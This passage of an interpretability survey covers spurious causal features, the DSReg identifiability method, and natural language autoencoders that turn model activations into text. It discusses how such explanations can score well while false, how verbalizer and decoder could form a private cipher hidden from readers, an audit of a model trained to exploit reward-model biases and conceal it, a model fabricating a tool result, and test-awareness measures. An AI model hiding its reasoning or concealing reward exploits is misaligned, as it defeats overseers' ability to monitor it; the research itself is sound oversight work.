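| Sentence | Code (z1, z2) | Activation (d, s) | Next verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a man | (−2, −1) | (−1, −2) | Singular |
| About a woman | (0, 1) | (1, −2) | Singular |
| About a man, with z1 from the woman's code | (0, −1) | (−1, 2) | Plural |

The map converted a difference in d into a change in s, so the intervention wrongly makes it look as if the subject's gender determines whether the verb is plural. Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They prove that an invertible linear map can create one when the inputs are clearly separated along one direction, vary little within each group, and lie far enough from the thresholds at which the output changes. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers rotations.

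The gender effect in Pythia-1B appeared with a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. This map rotates the activation and then applies a general linear transformation to two of its entries. It is implausible that English verbs work as this effect suggests, so this case mainly shows how easily the method can go wrong.

A second case is more worrying because the hypothesis was plausible. When Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers, it might store whether the ones digits produce a carry. The same kind of map found a variable that appeared to control the carry, and changing it shifted the answer by 10. But when Sutter and colleagues removed the variable's two dimensions, addition accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with about 99.1% after removing two random dimensions. The model therefore doesn't seem to need the supposed carry variable, though they caution that language models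 can sometimes compensate for removed parts.

Another clue is the angle between the direction that separates the inputs and the direction that changes the output. In both false cases, the two were perpendicular. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, where the model does use the feature, they could be aligned. Researchers can also test whether the same variable can produce an effect that makes no sense for it. The carry direction could be made to shift answers by amounts other than 10, which a real carry variable shouldn't do.

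### Prediction without a decoder

A joint-embedding model encodes two related observations, such as consecutive frames of a video, and learns to predict one code from the other. It has no decoder, so it never reconstructs the input. Giving every input the same code would make prediction trivial, so training must also keep the codes varied. LeJEPA (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) does this by pushing the codes towards a standard normal distribution.

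Under strong assumptions, this determines the codes more tightly than reconstruction does. Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026), in *DSReg*, start from an earlier theorem by Klindt and colleagues. Suppose the world has d independent factors z, each with a standard normal distribution, and that they change from one observation to the next by

z⁺ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh standard normal noise and ρ lies between 0 and 1. If the codes also have a standard normal distribution, the average squared distance between consecutive codes is at least 2(1 − ρ)d. Codes reach this minimum only if they equal the true factors up to a rotation or reflection.

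Unlike a reconstruction loss, this loss penalizes curved functions of the factors, because they change faster than the factors themselves. With one factor and ρ = 0.9, the code z has an average squared change of 2(1 − 0.9) = 0.2. The code (z² − 1)/√2 has the same mean and variance as z, but its correlation between observations is 0.9² = 0.81, so its average squared change is 0.38.

Rotations remain possible, as they do under a VAE's standard normal prior, because they also preserve the distances between codes. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a household robot that has to move a cup without disturbing a knife. If each code entry mixes the positions of both objects, the robot can't change one entry to move only the cup, even if the codes predict the next frame well.

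### Finding the rotation from what each factor affects

DSReg, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in October 2026, looks for the right rotation of the codes by choosing the one with the fewest dependencies. It counts one dependency whenever a code entry affects an observed variable.

Suppose the cup's position affects two pixels and the knife's position affects two others. With one code entry per object, there are four dependencies of a pixel on an entry. After a 45-degree rotation of the code, both entries affect all four pixels, so there are eight dependencies, and counting them is enough to detect the rotation.

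Zheng and colleagues prove that the sparsest rotation recovers every factor, up to order and sign, if two further conditions hold. The first, Structural Diversity, requires that no two factors have the same footprint. This is weaker than earlier conditions of the same kind because footprints may overlap, and one may contain another. The second rules out dependencies that cancel when the factors are mixed, by requiring that, for each observed variable, no fixed combination of its rates of change with respect to the factors that affect it is always zero.

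The need for the second condition is easy to miss. Take three observed variables:

x1 = z1 + z2, x2 = z1 − z2, x3 = z1

The factor z1 affects all three variables and z2 affects only the first two, which makes five dependencies. If the code instead stores (z1 + z2)/√2 and (z1 − z2)/√2, each entry affects x3 and only one of the first two variables. DSReg would prefer this wrong code because it has only four dependencies.

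The same problem arises whenever an observed variable is a linear function of two or more factors, because its rates of change with respect to those factors are constant and some combination of them cancels. If the observed variables were the activation's entries, this theorem, like the one for additive decoders, would therefore not apply to activations that are linear sums of features. It fits nonlinear observations such as images better, though the factors must still be normal and change at a common rate.

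DSReg avoids a reconstruction loss, but it still needs to estimate how the observations change with the code, which is the kind of information an autoencoder's decoder contains. Zheng and colleagues estimate this from pairs of observations and codes after training the encoder, so existing models can be reused. They report better recovery of individual factors in synthetic data and learned image encoders, without a loss in prediction. The guarantee for an existing encoder holds only if its codes already match the true factors up to a rotation or reflection, which is hard to verify when the factors are unknown.

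## Natural language autoencoders: when the code is a text

Most of the codes discussed so far are lists of numbers, and someone has to work out what each one means. The natural language autoencoder (NLA) of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoids this step because its code is a passage of English. However, a reader may believe a sentence that is fluent but false.

### From activation to text and back

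The activation verbalizer (AV) writes the text and the activation reconstructor (AR) decodes it. Both start as copies of the target model, which stays frozen and supplies the activations.

A language model normally converts each input token into a vector, called an embedding, before the first layer. The AV's prompt asks for a description of a vector in four or five snippets and contains a placeholder where the vector belongs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replace the placeholder's embedding with the activation, rescaled to a fixed length. The AV then writes its explanation one token at a time, sampling each from its predicted probabilities.

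The AR keeps only the target model's layers up to the one that the activations come from, which for the Claude models was usually about two thirds of the way through. It reads the explanation inside a short prompt and takes the state at the last token. Šekrst and Geld point out that this is the state of a model that has just read a description, whereas the goal is the state of a model reading the original text. The AR therefore multiplies the last-token state by a learned matrix and adds a learned vector, which moves the result into the right region of activation space.

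Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation to length 1. The squared distance between two such vectors is 2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between them. It is 0 if they point the same way and 4 if they point in opposite directions (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*). An activation's original length therefore has no effect on the explanations an NLA produces for it.

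### A warm start on Claude's summaries

Copies of the target model can't do either job without further training. An untrained AV has never received a middle-layer activation in place of an embedding, and it outputs nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore cut texts off at random points, recorded the activation at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 describe the truncated text. They trained the AV to produce Claude's description from the activation, and the AR to produce the activation from the description.

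Claude had to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the point where a passage broke off, and list the features the model would need most for predicting the next words, ending with the role of the last token. For a passage on Korean history that broke off at "the Annals of the Jos", Claude wrote that the dynasty's name still needed finishing and that the passage had the style of a formal chronicle. Claude never saw the activation, so such descriptions are educated guesses about what it encodes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions introduce unknown biases.

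After the warm start, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is typically between 0.3 and 0.4.

### Training on the reconstruction error

The rest of training minimizes

L = average of ‖x − AR(z)‖²

over activations x and over the texts z that the AV writes for them. Each step goes as follows:

1. The AV writes several texts for each activation in a batch.
2. The AR decodes every text, and a gradient step moves its outputs closer to the activation. This is ordinary regression, with texts as inputs and activations as targets.
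3. Each text earns a reward, which is higher the smaller its reconstruction error, and a step of reinforcement learning makes texts with high rewards more probable.

The AV can't learn by regression because there is no correct text to imitate. A small change in its weights changes only the probability that it writes a given text, not the text itself. For open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use GRPO, which compares the texts written for the same activation. If three texts have squared errors of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the first becomes more probable and the third less probable. If two texts have the same error, the reward favors neither.

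*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) gives a recipe for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, that uses 500 steps, each with 256 activations and 8 texts per activation.

The AV's objective also penalizes drift from the warm start through the term β × KL(AV ‖ AV₀), where AV₀ is the AV at the start of reinforcement learning. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, this keeps the explanations fluent.

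The FVE grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling adds about the same amount. The NLAs for three Claude models finished training with an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

### A check that needs no labels

*Activation Oracles* also turns activations into text, by training language models to answer questions about them. This training needs questions with known answers. In one example from an existing dataset, an instruction told an assistant to construct a paradox involving quantum mechanics, so the researchers knew what a correct answer about the assistant's next reply should contain. But they have nothing to compare the model's answer with when nobody knows what an activation contains.

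Researchers can compare an NLA's reconstruction with the original activation, so any activation can serve as a training example without a label. During the warm start, however, Claude's descriptions serve as labels of a sort.

The AV also receives no question that could hint at the answer. An oracle asked whether the model represents the user as a Russian speaker might guess from the question. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA's explanations mentioned Russian well before the answer began, although nobody had asked about it. These explanations led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data that paired English translations of prompts with untranslated responses.

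This doesn't make oracles worse in general. *Activation Oracles* reports that oracles can recover facts a model learned in fine-tuning but that don't appear in its input. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned AVs into oracles by training them on questions, AVs with more reconstruction training didn't always answer better.

### Why many texts decode to nearly the same vector

The AR sees several texts for each activation, all with the same target. Let m be the average of its outputs for the texts about one activation x. The average squared error then has two parts:

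average of ‖x − AR(z)‖² = ‖x − m‖² + average of ‖AR(z) − m‖²

The last term measures how much the outputs differ from each other. As with any random encoder, the AR can reduce the loss by making them equal. If the FVE is 0.7, this term averages at most 30% of the activations' variance. Two texts about the same activation then decode to vectors whose average squared distance is at most 30% of that between two randomly chosen activations.

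This is a problem when the texts differ in meaning, which can happen because the AR can learn to ignore words that matter to a reader. For a given text, the output with the smallest expected error is the average of the activations for which the AV writes that text. Suppose the AV recognizes passages about Korea's Joseon dynasty but names one of its kings at random. Explanations that name Jungjong then come from the same mix of activations as those that name Sejong, so the best AR decodes them to the same vector. It would also ignore the word "not" if the AV inserted it at random. Such invented details hurt reconstruction only by taking up space.

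Existing NLAs can map many different explanations to nearly the same activation. *Some observations about NLA explanations* examines the NLA for Gemma 3 12B, whose explanations nearly always have three parts: the kind of document, a quotation with some comment, and the role of the last token. Deleting the first two parts increased the error only a little, while deleting the last part increased it a lot. But replacing parts with text from an unrelated explanation consistently increased the error more than deleting them, so the first two parts still have some effect on the AR's output.

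In *NLA explanations can be shortened without harming*, a small length penalty during training made explanations 28% shorter and left the FVE almost unchanged.

Texts about different activations are much easier to tell apart. Chalnev independently developed a similar method, and Denamganaï reports that its texts were matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. In *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, Chalnev still calls the texts "very lossy" and considers them mostly guesses about the surrounding context.

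### What makes the text readable

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that the reconstruction objective does not require an explanation to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. For example, if the AV swapped the words "friendly" and "hostile" in its explanations and the AR swapped them back before decoding, the FVE would stay the same, but a reader would mistake friendly remarks for hostile ones. The FVE would also stay the same if the AV used a cipher that turned every explanation into gibberish and the AR reversed it. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs did degenerate into garbled text while their FVE rose.

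The warm start gives the AV ordinary English to begin with, and descriptions that roughly fit what the target model was reading. The penalty then makes it costly to move away from them. For a fixed AR, the AV that best balances the reward r against the penalty satisfies

AV(z) / AV(z′) = AV₀(z) / AV₀(z′) × exp((r(z) − r(z′)) / β)

for any two texts z and z′ about the same activation. If both decode to the same vector, their rewards are equal and the last factor is 1, so the odds between them are the same as after the warm start. The warm start thus has the role that the prior had in choosing among the codes of one fibre.

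Suppose the AV starts three times as likely to write "The speaker is teasing" as "The speaker is hostile". If the two decode to the same vector, the odds stay at 3 to 1. If the hostile version earns 0.02 more reward and β is 0.01, the value Bazzani and Mossing use, the odds shift to about 2.5 to 1 in favour of the hostile version. The numbers would differ in practice because GRPO rescales the rewards, but even a small difference in reconstruction can outweigh the warm start.

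The warm start and the penalty keep the AV close to Claude's way of describing texts. Neither tests whether a claim is true of the activation, so any truth they contribute comes from Claude's guesses. Bad guesses would barely lower the FVE. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an NLA that started from deliberately false descriptions reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an ordinary one.

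Reinforcement learning does remove some useless material. When the same researchers ended each of Claude's descriptions with a call for the destruction of Carthage, the AV learned to repeat it and then dropped it within 100 steps. They think the AV dropped it because explanations have a length limit, and other words in that space could help the AR.

The AV could also get a good reconstruction by copying the text the target model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that explanations sometimes quote whole sentences, but an explanation has fewer than 500 tokens and the training contexts are longer, so it can't reproduce everything. A short excerpt may be enough, however. When Bazzani and Mossing trained an AR on only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no explanation, it reached an FVE of 0.64. Such excerpts are easy to read but contain only information already in the transcript.

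### Paraphrases, translations and deleted claims

If the AV and the AR had developed a private code, it would probably depend on the exact wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such a code by altering finished explanations before decoding them. Paraphrasing an explanation, translating it into French or shuffling its bullet points lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow over the course of training. The AR therefore seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the sentences and to map paraphrases to nearly the same activation. According to work that Denamganaï cites, one model's AR can also use explanations from another model's AV, although this loses the equivalent of 20–60% of the gain from reinforcement learning.

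These tests can detect a code hidden in the wording, but not a wrong meaning. If the AV had swapped "friendly" and "hostile", a French translation would contain the same swap, and an AR that had learned to undo the swap in English might still undo it in French.

Two other changes lowered the FVE considerably: condensing the explanation to two or three sentences, and making it coherent, partly by removing contradictory claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected this, since both changes remove information. But the drop from the second change suggests that the AR was using the contradictions, even though contradictory claims can't both be true.

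To test whether true claims help reconstruction more than false ones, the researchers used explanations by the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the claims about the input text and checked them against it, and the researchers then deleted claims one at a time. On average, deleting true claims increased the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text's topic increased it more than deleting unrelated false ones. Both patterns were noisy in individual texts, so the AR's reconstruction error is at best a weak check on a single claim.

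A false claim can help the decoder reconstruct an activation when part of the claim is right. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation cited the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which the passage didn't mention, but the name still points to the right country and subject. Such errors are common. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for this NLA, claims about themes held up 64% of the time, compared with 28% for claims about named entities and 24% for claims about details.

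The share of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, while reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that one might have expected that share to fall, because true claims are more useful to the AR. This may be partly because the AR learns to ignore details that the AV invents at random, so training puts little pressure on the AV to stop inventing them. The researchers also found that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the explanations of neighbouring tokens, so they look for recurring themes and put less trust in single statements.

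Bazzani and Mossing tried to fix the problem during training by having another language model score the accuracy of each explanation's claims and adding that score to the reward. When they added the score from the beginning, the explanations made fewer false claims, mainly by becoming vague. Adding it only for a final 50 steps made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, with much less vagueness.

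### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also edited explanations to see whether the target model would respond. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 tends to finish the couplet with the word "rabbit". The explanation for the line break, before the model has written any of the second line, already mentions a rabbit. The experiment had three steps:

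1. They changed the rabbit in the explanation to a mouse, and made matching changes such as "carrots" to "cheese" and "habit" to "house".
2. They decoded the original and the edited explanation with the AR and subtracted the first vector from the second.
3. They rescaled this difference, added it to the model's activation at the line break, and let the model finish the couplet.

With a strong enough push, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending with "a mouse in a house of a cat".

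Adding the difference preserves the part of the activation the AR can't reconstruct and cancels any error the two reconstructions share. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead replaced the activation with the reconstruction from the edited text, Opus 4.6's behaviour didn't change. But the replacement worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA at the layer where earlier research had located the rhyme planning.

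The reconstruction loss doesn't determine how the AR decodes a text that the AV wouldn't write, so this result provides evidence about edited codes that the FVE doesn't. It shows that the AR decodes the two explanations differently, and that the difference between its outputs can steer the model. It is weaker evidence that the original explanation was correct, because the edited text contains the word "mouse" and the added vector might make the model more likely to write "mouse" whatever it had been planning.

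Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this concern, and one of their experiments partly addresses it. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number after revealing in the system prompt that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations for one token of the system prompt. Adding the resulting difference made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did, even though the edit added no mention of odd numbers. But the setup is fragile, and the model's preference for even numbers doesn't seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface.

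Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influences the answer, but they don't accept that the experiment reveals a belief about rewards. The added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond much as it would if told in a prompt that even numbers are penalized. The edit would then have the same effect whether the activation encoded a belief, the task's instructions or a tendency towards certain answers.

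## Whether a text that reconstructs an activation also describes it truly

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) can get a good reconstruction score with explanations that are mostly false. Researchers have found this by training NLAs on different kinds of text and comparing their scores, which can show that different encoder-decoder pairs reconstruct equally well. They have also changed single claims in the explanations from a single trained NLA, which can show that its decoder maps different texts to nearly the same activation.

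### An NLA that learned from false descriptions

In work that Denamganaï summarizes, Zhang and Turner trained the NLA that started from deliberately false but on-topic descriptions. It explained activations of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained a control NLA the same way, except that it started from Claude's ordinary descriptions.

After the warm start, the AR trained on false descriptions had an FVE of only 0.33, compared with 0.61 for the control. Reinforcement learning closed nearly all of this gap, but it didn't make the explanations equally accurate. Zhang and Turner had another version of Claude split the explanations of 1,000 new texts into claims and compare each claim with the text:

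| Starting descriptions | Final FVE | Plausible claims after the warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

"Plausible" means that a claim fits the input text. An implausible claim could be true of the activation, but this is unlikely. The control is also a poor standard of truth, because more than nine in ten of its claims were implausible. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 makes far more accurate claims with an FVE of 0.61, although scores for different models aren't strictly comparable.

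The control's claims became less plausible during reinforcement learning, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that explanations become more informative. Both can happen in one training run. Bazzani and Mossing ran several tests on NLAs for Qwen3-8B over the course of training, and every score rose during the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations became worse at revealing when a book was written and how the model had solved a math problem.

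Zhang and Turner offer two explanations for the similar FVEs. One is that a few true details are enough to produce them. Claude was told to make every statement false, but it nearly always quoted the end of the text correctly. Its description of an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art placed the art's origins in Portuguese fishing villages but gave the right final word, "wheat". In a side experiment, an NLA whose starting descriptions covered only the end of each text reached an FVE of 0.67.

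The other explanation is that the false claims follow a pattern. If Claude tends to invent Portuguese villages for texts about Latin American crafts, the AR can learn to decode "Portuguese villages" as Latin American crafts.

These explanations correspond to the two kinds of non-uniqueness. If the AR relies on the final words and ignores most other claims, one decoder maps many true and false texts to nearly the same activation. If the AR has learned what the false claims stand for, the two NLAs use different codes, as they would if one swapped "friendly" and "hostile". Decoding each NLA's explanations with the other's AR would help distinguish these cases. An AR that ignores the false claims should lose little accuracy, while one trained on a different code should lose a lot.

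Training removed the repeated call for the destruction of Carthage and other material that was useless for reconstruction. In a harder version, Zhang and Turner had Claude weave a love of Carthage into its descriptions, for example by comparing a list to the city's merchant networks. After 100 steps, 9% of explanations still mentioned Carthage. After 200 steps, 0.6% did, and by the end 2 in 1,000 did, neither approvingly. Such metaphors take up space without helping the AR. Reconstruction training is less likely to remove a false claim that varies with the activation, because that claim can help the AR.

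A quick follow-up experiment used the last 64 tokens of each text for the warm start instead of a description. The AV copied these tokens poorly, and the FVE after the warm start was 0.19. Reinforcement learning raised it to 0.67. The resulting explanations read like invented passages in a similar style or on a similar subject. For a passage by Aristophanes about learning from one's enemies, the AV wrote solemn prose about friendship. NLAs that started by describing, misdescribing or quoting the input ended with almost the same FVE.

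### Telling activations apart and telling claims apart

Denamganaï distinguishes two uses of an explanation: identification, which is working out which activation a text belongs to, and discrimination, which is telling true from false accounts of the same activation. Safety researchers need discrimination because they already know which activation the NLA was reading and want to know whether a claim about it is true. NLA training compares each reconstruction with one target activation but never compares two accounts of that activation.

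To test both abilities, Denamganaï took 40 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a released NLA for that model. The test scored each account c of an activation x by

score(c) = cos(AR(c), x)

which is higher when the reconstruction points in nearly the same direction as the activation. For identification, where the AV's own explanation won all 320 comparisons, it competed with eight explanations from other conversations at a time.

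For the discrimination test, a language model that had taken no part in the NLA's training changed single claims in the explanations, such as replacing "trademark" with "copyright" in one conversation. An AI judge rated 48% of these edits as changing the meaning, and Denamganaï kept only those. The original explanation's success rate was 60.2%, with a 95% interval of 47.1% to 72.8%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

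The AR was probably still somewhat sensitive to the false claims. When Denamganaï replaced single words without checking whether the claim became false, the original won between 48.0% and 50.9% of the time across six methods. Denamganaï had predicted that fluent false claims would be harder to reject than these replacements, but they were slightly easier to reject.

The false explanations identified their activations almost as well as the originals did. Denamganaï picked the right activation out of 40 in 94.9% of cases using the false explanations and 95.0% using the originals.

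**Why a false claim changes the score so little.** The AR's reconstruction already misses the activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one token moves the reconstruction by about 1.6 degrees, almost at a right angle to the existing error. For angles this small, Pythagoras' theorem gives a good approximation of the new error:

√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 degrees

Denamganaï found that one false claim in an explanation increased the reconstruction error by only 0.06 degrees on average. Using another conversation's explanation increased it by 23.86 degrees. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much as the false claim did. A reward based on this error would therefore be higher for an explanation that keeps the original wording but contains a false claim than for an accurate paraphrase.

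This is a harmful case of non-uniqueness under one fixed decoder, because a reader would draw different conclusions from "trademark" than from "copyright".

The test covers only one released NLA and one activation from near the end of each conversation. It also assumes that the AV's own explanation is true. If most of the original claims were false, as in Zhang and Turner's control, many comparisons would be between two false claims, and a score near 50% would be less surprising. But the test has an advantage over a person reading the explanation, because it compares the AR's output with the real activation, which the reader never sees.

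All the altered claims were also about the conversation's content, so anyone with the transcript could check them. Denamganaï didn't test claims about what the model plans or intends, and the NLA could do better or worse on those.

### Claims that the reconstruction doesn't need

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and found that its reconstructions were well above chance but depended on as few as about 2% of the specific claims in its explanations. Replacing a claim with a false alternative often left the reconstruction unchanged. One decoder can therefore map explanations with many different specific claims to roughly the same activation, as long as they convey the gist of the input.

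Dingeto also trained NLAs on synthetic data for which the correct descriptions were known exactly. Ordinary training consistently produced private codes, in which the AR relied on false wording to reconstruct the activation, so correcting the wording would make the reconstruction worse. Such an encoder-decoder pair differs from one that uses the same words truthfully, even if both reconstruct equally well.

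Denamganaï looked for private wording in the released NLA and found little. When an outside model paraphrased explanations, the median change in the reconstruction was 2.1% of the distance to another activation's explanation. Shuffling the words moved it by 15.2% of that distance, so the AR relies more on word order than on the exact choice of words. These results don't rule out the kind of code Dingeto found, because a faithful paraphrase of a false claim is also false, and the AR might decode both the same way. About 5% of the paraphrases moved the reconstruction by more than a quarter of the distance to another activation's explanation, and reading the texts didn't reveal which ones would.

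Retrieval scores, such as the 95.7% that Chalnev's texts reached among 1,000 candidates, can be high despite both problems. According to Denamganaï, Chalnev took this result mostly as evidence that the round trip worked, not that the descriptions were good. Linear probes classified the same activations better than Chalnev's decoder did.

A rough summary of a conversation is often enough to distinguish it from 999 others, no matter how many details are wrong. Denamganaï also cites Anurin's finding that much of the reconstruction quality of released NLAs came from common-sense summaries of the prompt. During reinforcement learning, the FVE rose while the explanations' success at revealing behaviours planted in a model fell or fluctuated.

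### Enough information is not the same as a true description

Šekrst and Geld distinguish between identifying an activation and describing it truly, which gives a general reason to expect such results. A good reconstruction doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, meaning that the activation does what the explanation claims.

An explanation might claim that an activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim identifies the activation, and the second describes its role in the model. If the decoder needs only the first claim, deleting the second or replacing it with "the model is estimating the reader's social class" would not change the reconstruction score. If the second claim does affect the reconstruction, it improves the score by moving the reconstructed vector closer to the activation, whether or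 not the claim is true.

They contrast this with an intervention by Lindsey and colleagues, who asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An analysis of the model's internal features suggested that it first represented Texas and then answered Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered Sacramento. If the feature hadn't represented the state, replacing it probably wouldn't have produced that answer.

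Two texts can reconstruct an activation equally well even if only one describes how the model arrived at it. Suppose, as an idealized case, that a decoder recovers only the idea of Texas from a text. It would then decode "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" to the same vector, which puts them in the same fibre (the set of texts that decode to one vector). But only the first phrase tells a reader how the model got from Dallas to Texas.

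The deletion experiments by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't clearly count against the argument, even though deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Šekrst and Geld point out that these were all claims about the input text, so the experiments didn't test any characterizations. The results also fit a simpler account, in which the score depends on how close a claim is to the right topic. True claims are usually closest, related false claims are further away, and unrelated ones are furthest. The share of false claims stayed flat during training, which also fits this account.

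The argument shows that a text can get a good reconstruction score and still describe the activation falsely, but not how often this happens. Denamganaï's and Dingeto's measurements suggest that many specific claims about the input can change with almost no effect on the score. Nobody has comparable measurements for claims about a model's intentions, because making them would require knowing the intentions.

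### The reply from audits and steering

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat an explanation as a hypothesis even when it reconstructs the activation, and they check it by other means. In one case, a model ignored the output of a rigged tool and repeated its own earlier answer. The explanations described the model as using a cached answer, and a separate analysis of the model's internal features confirmed this.

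They also tested NLAs in an auditing game on a model that researchers had trained to exploit biases in a reward model and hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor with an NLA found the root cause without access to the training data. According to Šekrst and Geld, auditors with earlier tools such as sparse autoencoders had needed that data. An auditor would be unlikely to succeed with an NLA whose explanations were unrelated to the model's internal state.

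*Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that explanations contain information from the activations. The researchers used copies of four language models that had been fine-tuned to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. They applied each original model's AV to its fine-tuned copies without retraining the AV. At positions where the prompt was identical for all three words, the explanations named the copy's own word 12–25% of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time. The prompt alone can't explain this difference.

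Bazzani and Mossing tested whether explanations contain facts that a model doesn't report when asked. They gave Qwen3-8B either a document or NLA explanations of its own activations on that document, then asked it about the writer's age or native language, or the period of a book. Qwen answered more accurately from the explanations than from the documents for almost all of the 32 wordings of each question. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen when both had only the documents, so the documents contained the information and the explanations made it easier to use.

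In another test, a broken tool made a clerical task impossible and Qwen made up the missing result. The explanations sometimes described the result as fake, using phrases such as "mock license records", while only about 1% of explanations for honest transcripts did so. Because the transcript also showed that the task was impossible, the AV could in principle have inferred the fabrication from information about the context, even though the explanations seem to be evidence of how Qwen represented its answer.

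Bazzani and Mossing's least encouraging test asked whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They repeated each question without the hint to see whether the model would have answered differently. The explanations stopped getting better at predicting this after the first 100 steps, and none of the changes to the NLA helped. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, whom Bazzani and Mossing cite, found that NLAs were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. These results matter for Šekrst and Geld's argument because an accurate characterization should help with such predictions. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little of the information needed to make them.

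The reply is a good argument for using NLAs to find hypotheses. It doesn't show that reconstruction is a test of truth, because the evidence for each successful explanation came from other sources. We also can't tell from the successful cases how often similar explanations would mislead an auditor.

Outside evidence is hardest to get where researchers most want to use NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their measure of whether a model suspects it is being tested changed as expected when they made prompts more realistic or steered the model. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use, but that state might represent artificial wording or a benchmark's format, and the measure would still have changed in the same way. Steering has a similar limit, as in the experiment with rewards and penalties.

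### Proposed repairs

The simplest fix is to change the evaluation. Denamganaï recommends testing NLAs against false accounts that are as specific as the true one, because reconstruction and retrieval scores can both be excellent when discrimination is near chance. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, already compare candidates in a related method, though theirs are short concepts such as "black hole" and aren't matched for specificity. They score each candidate against the activation, then swap one concept's representation for another's and check whether the model's answer changes. When they added the correct concept to the candidates, it ranked in the top ten for 80.2–98.8% of prompts, depending on the model and version of the method. The range was 23.1–61.9% when the method had to find the candidates itself, so a good scoring rule helps little unless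 the right account is among the candidates.

**Training with rivals.** Denamganaï also proposes adding true and false accounts to the training objective. A typical loss of this kind is

max(0, γ − score of the true account + score of the best rival)

where the scores depend on the AV's explanation and γ is the required margin. With a margin of 0.05, a true account that scores 0.93 and a rival that scores 0.92 would give a loss of 0.04. The loss reaches zero only when the true account leads by the full margin, so a difference such as "trademark" against "copyright" would matter even if it barely affected reconstruction. Nobody has yet shown that this works for NLAs. The rivals would have to be false and well written, or the NLA might learn to detect editing instead of falsehood.

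Bazzani and Mossing added an accuracy reward of 0.0213 × (s − 5)/4 to the reconstruction reward, where s was the AI judge's score from 1 to 9, so the accuracy reward ranged from −0.0213 to +0.0213. Using it throughout training made the explanations vague. For a text about a Korean language programme at Cornell, the ordinary NLA wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola, while the supervised NLA described an "academic event" at a university.

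An explanation can easily avoid false claims by being vague. For example, "the model is processing text" is true of every activation. Denamganaï measures how informative a claim is as −log μ, where μ is the share of activations for which the claim is true. A claim that is always true scores 0, and one that is true of 1 activation in 1,000 scores about 6.9. Testing explanations against matched rivals should discourage vagueness more directly, because an explanation that mentions only "legal compliance" gives no reason to prefer "trademark" to "copyright".

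Limiting the accuracy reward to the last 50 steps avoided most of the vagueness, but it made the explanations less sensitive to concepts the researchers injected into the activations. The judge also ignored claims about the model's inner state because it couldn't check them. Those claims would improve only if rewarding accuracy in other claims made the explanations more accurate in general.

Dingeto proposes RECAP, a decodability supervision method that trains the model under study to make chosen content easier to decode from its activations. A separate probe can then check the NLA's claims about that content. On a pretrained model, the probe ranked a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, versus 82% without RECAP. The probe provides evidence that doesn't depend on the AR, but only for content researchers chose in advance. When an adversary edited explanations to maximize their score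 while lying, the edits removed about 87% of the penalty for the lie, so the score can't be trusted when explanations are optimized for it.

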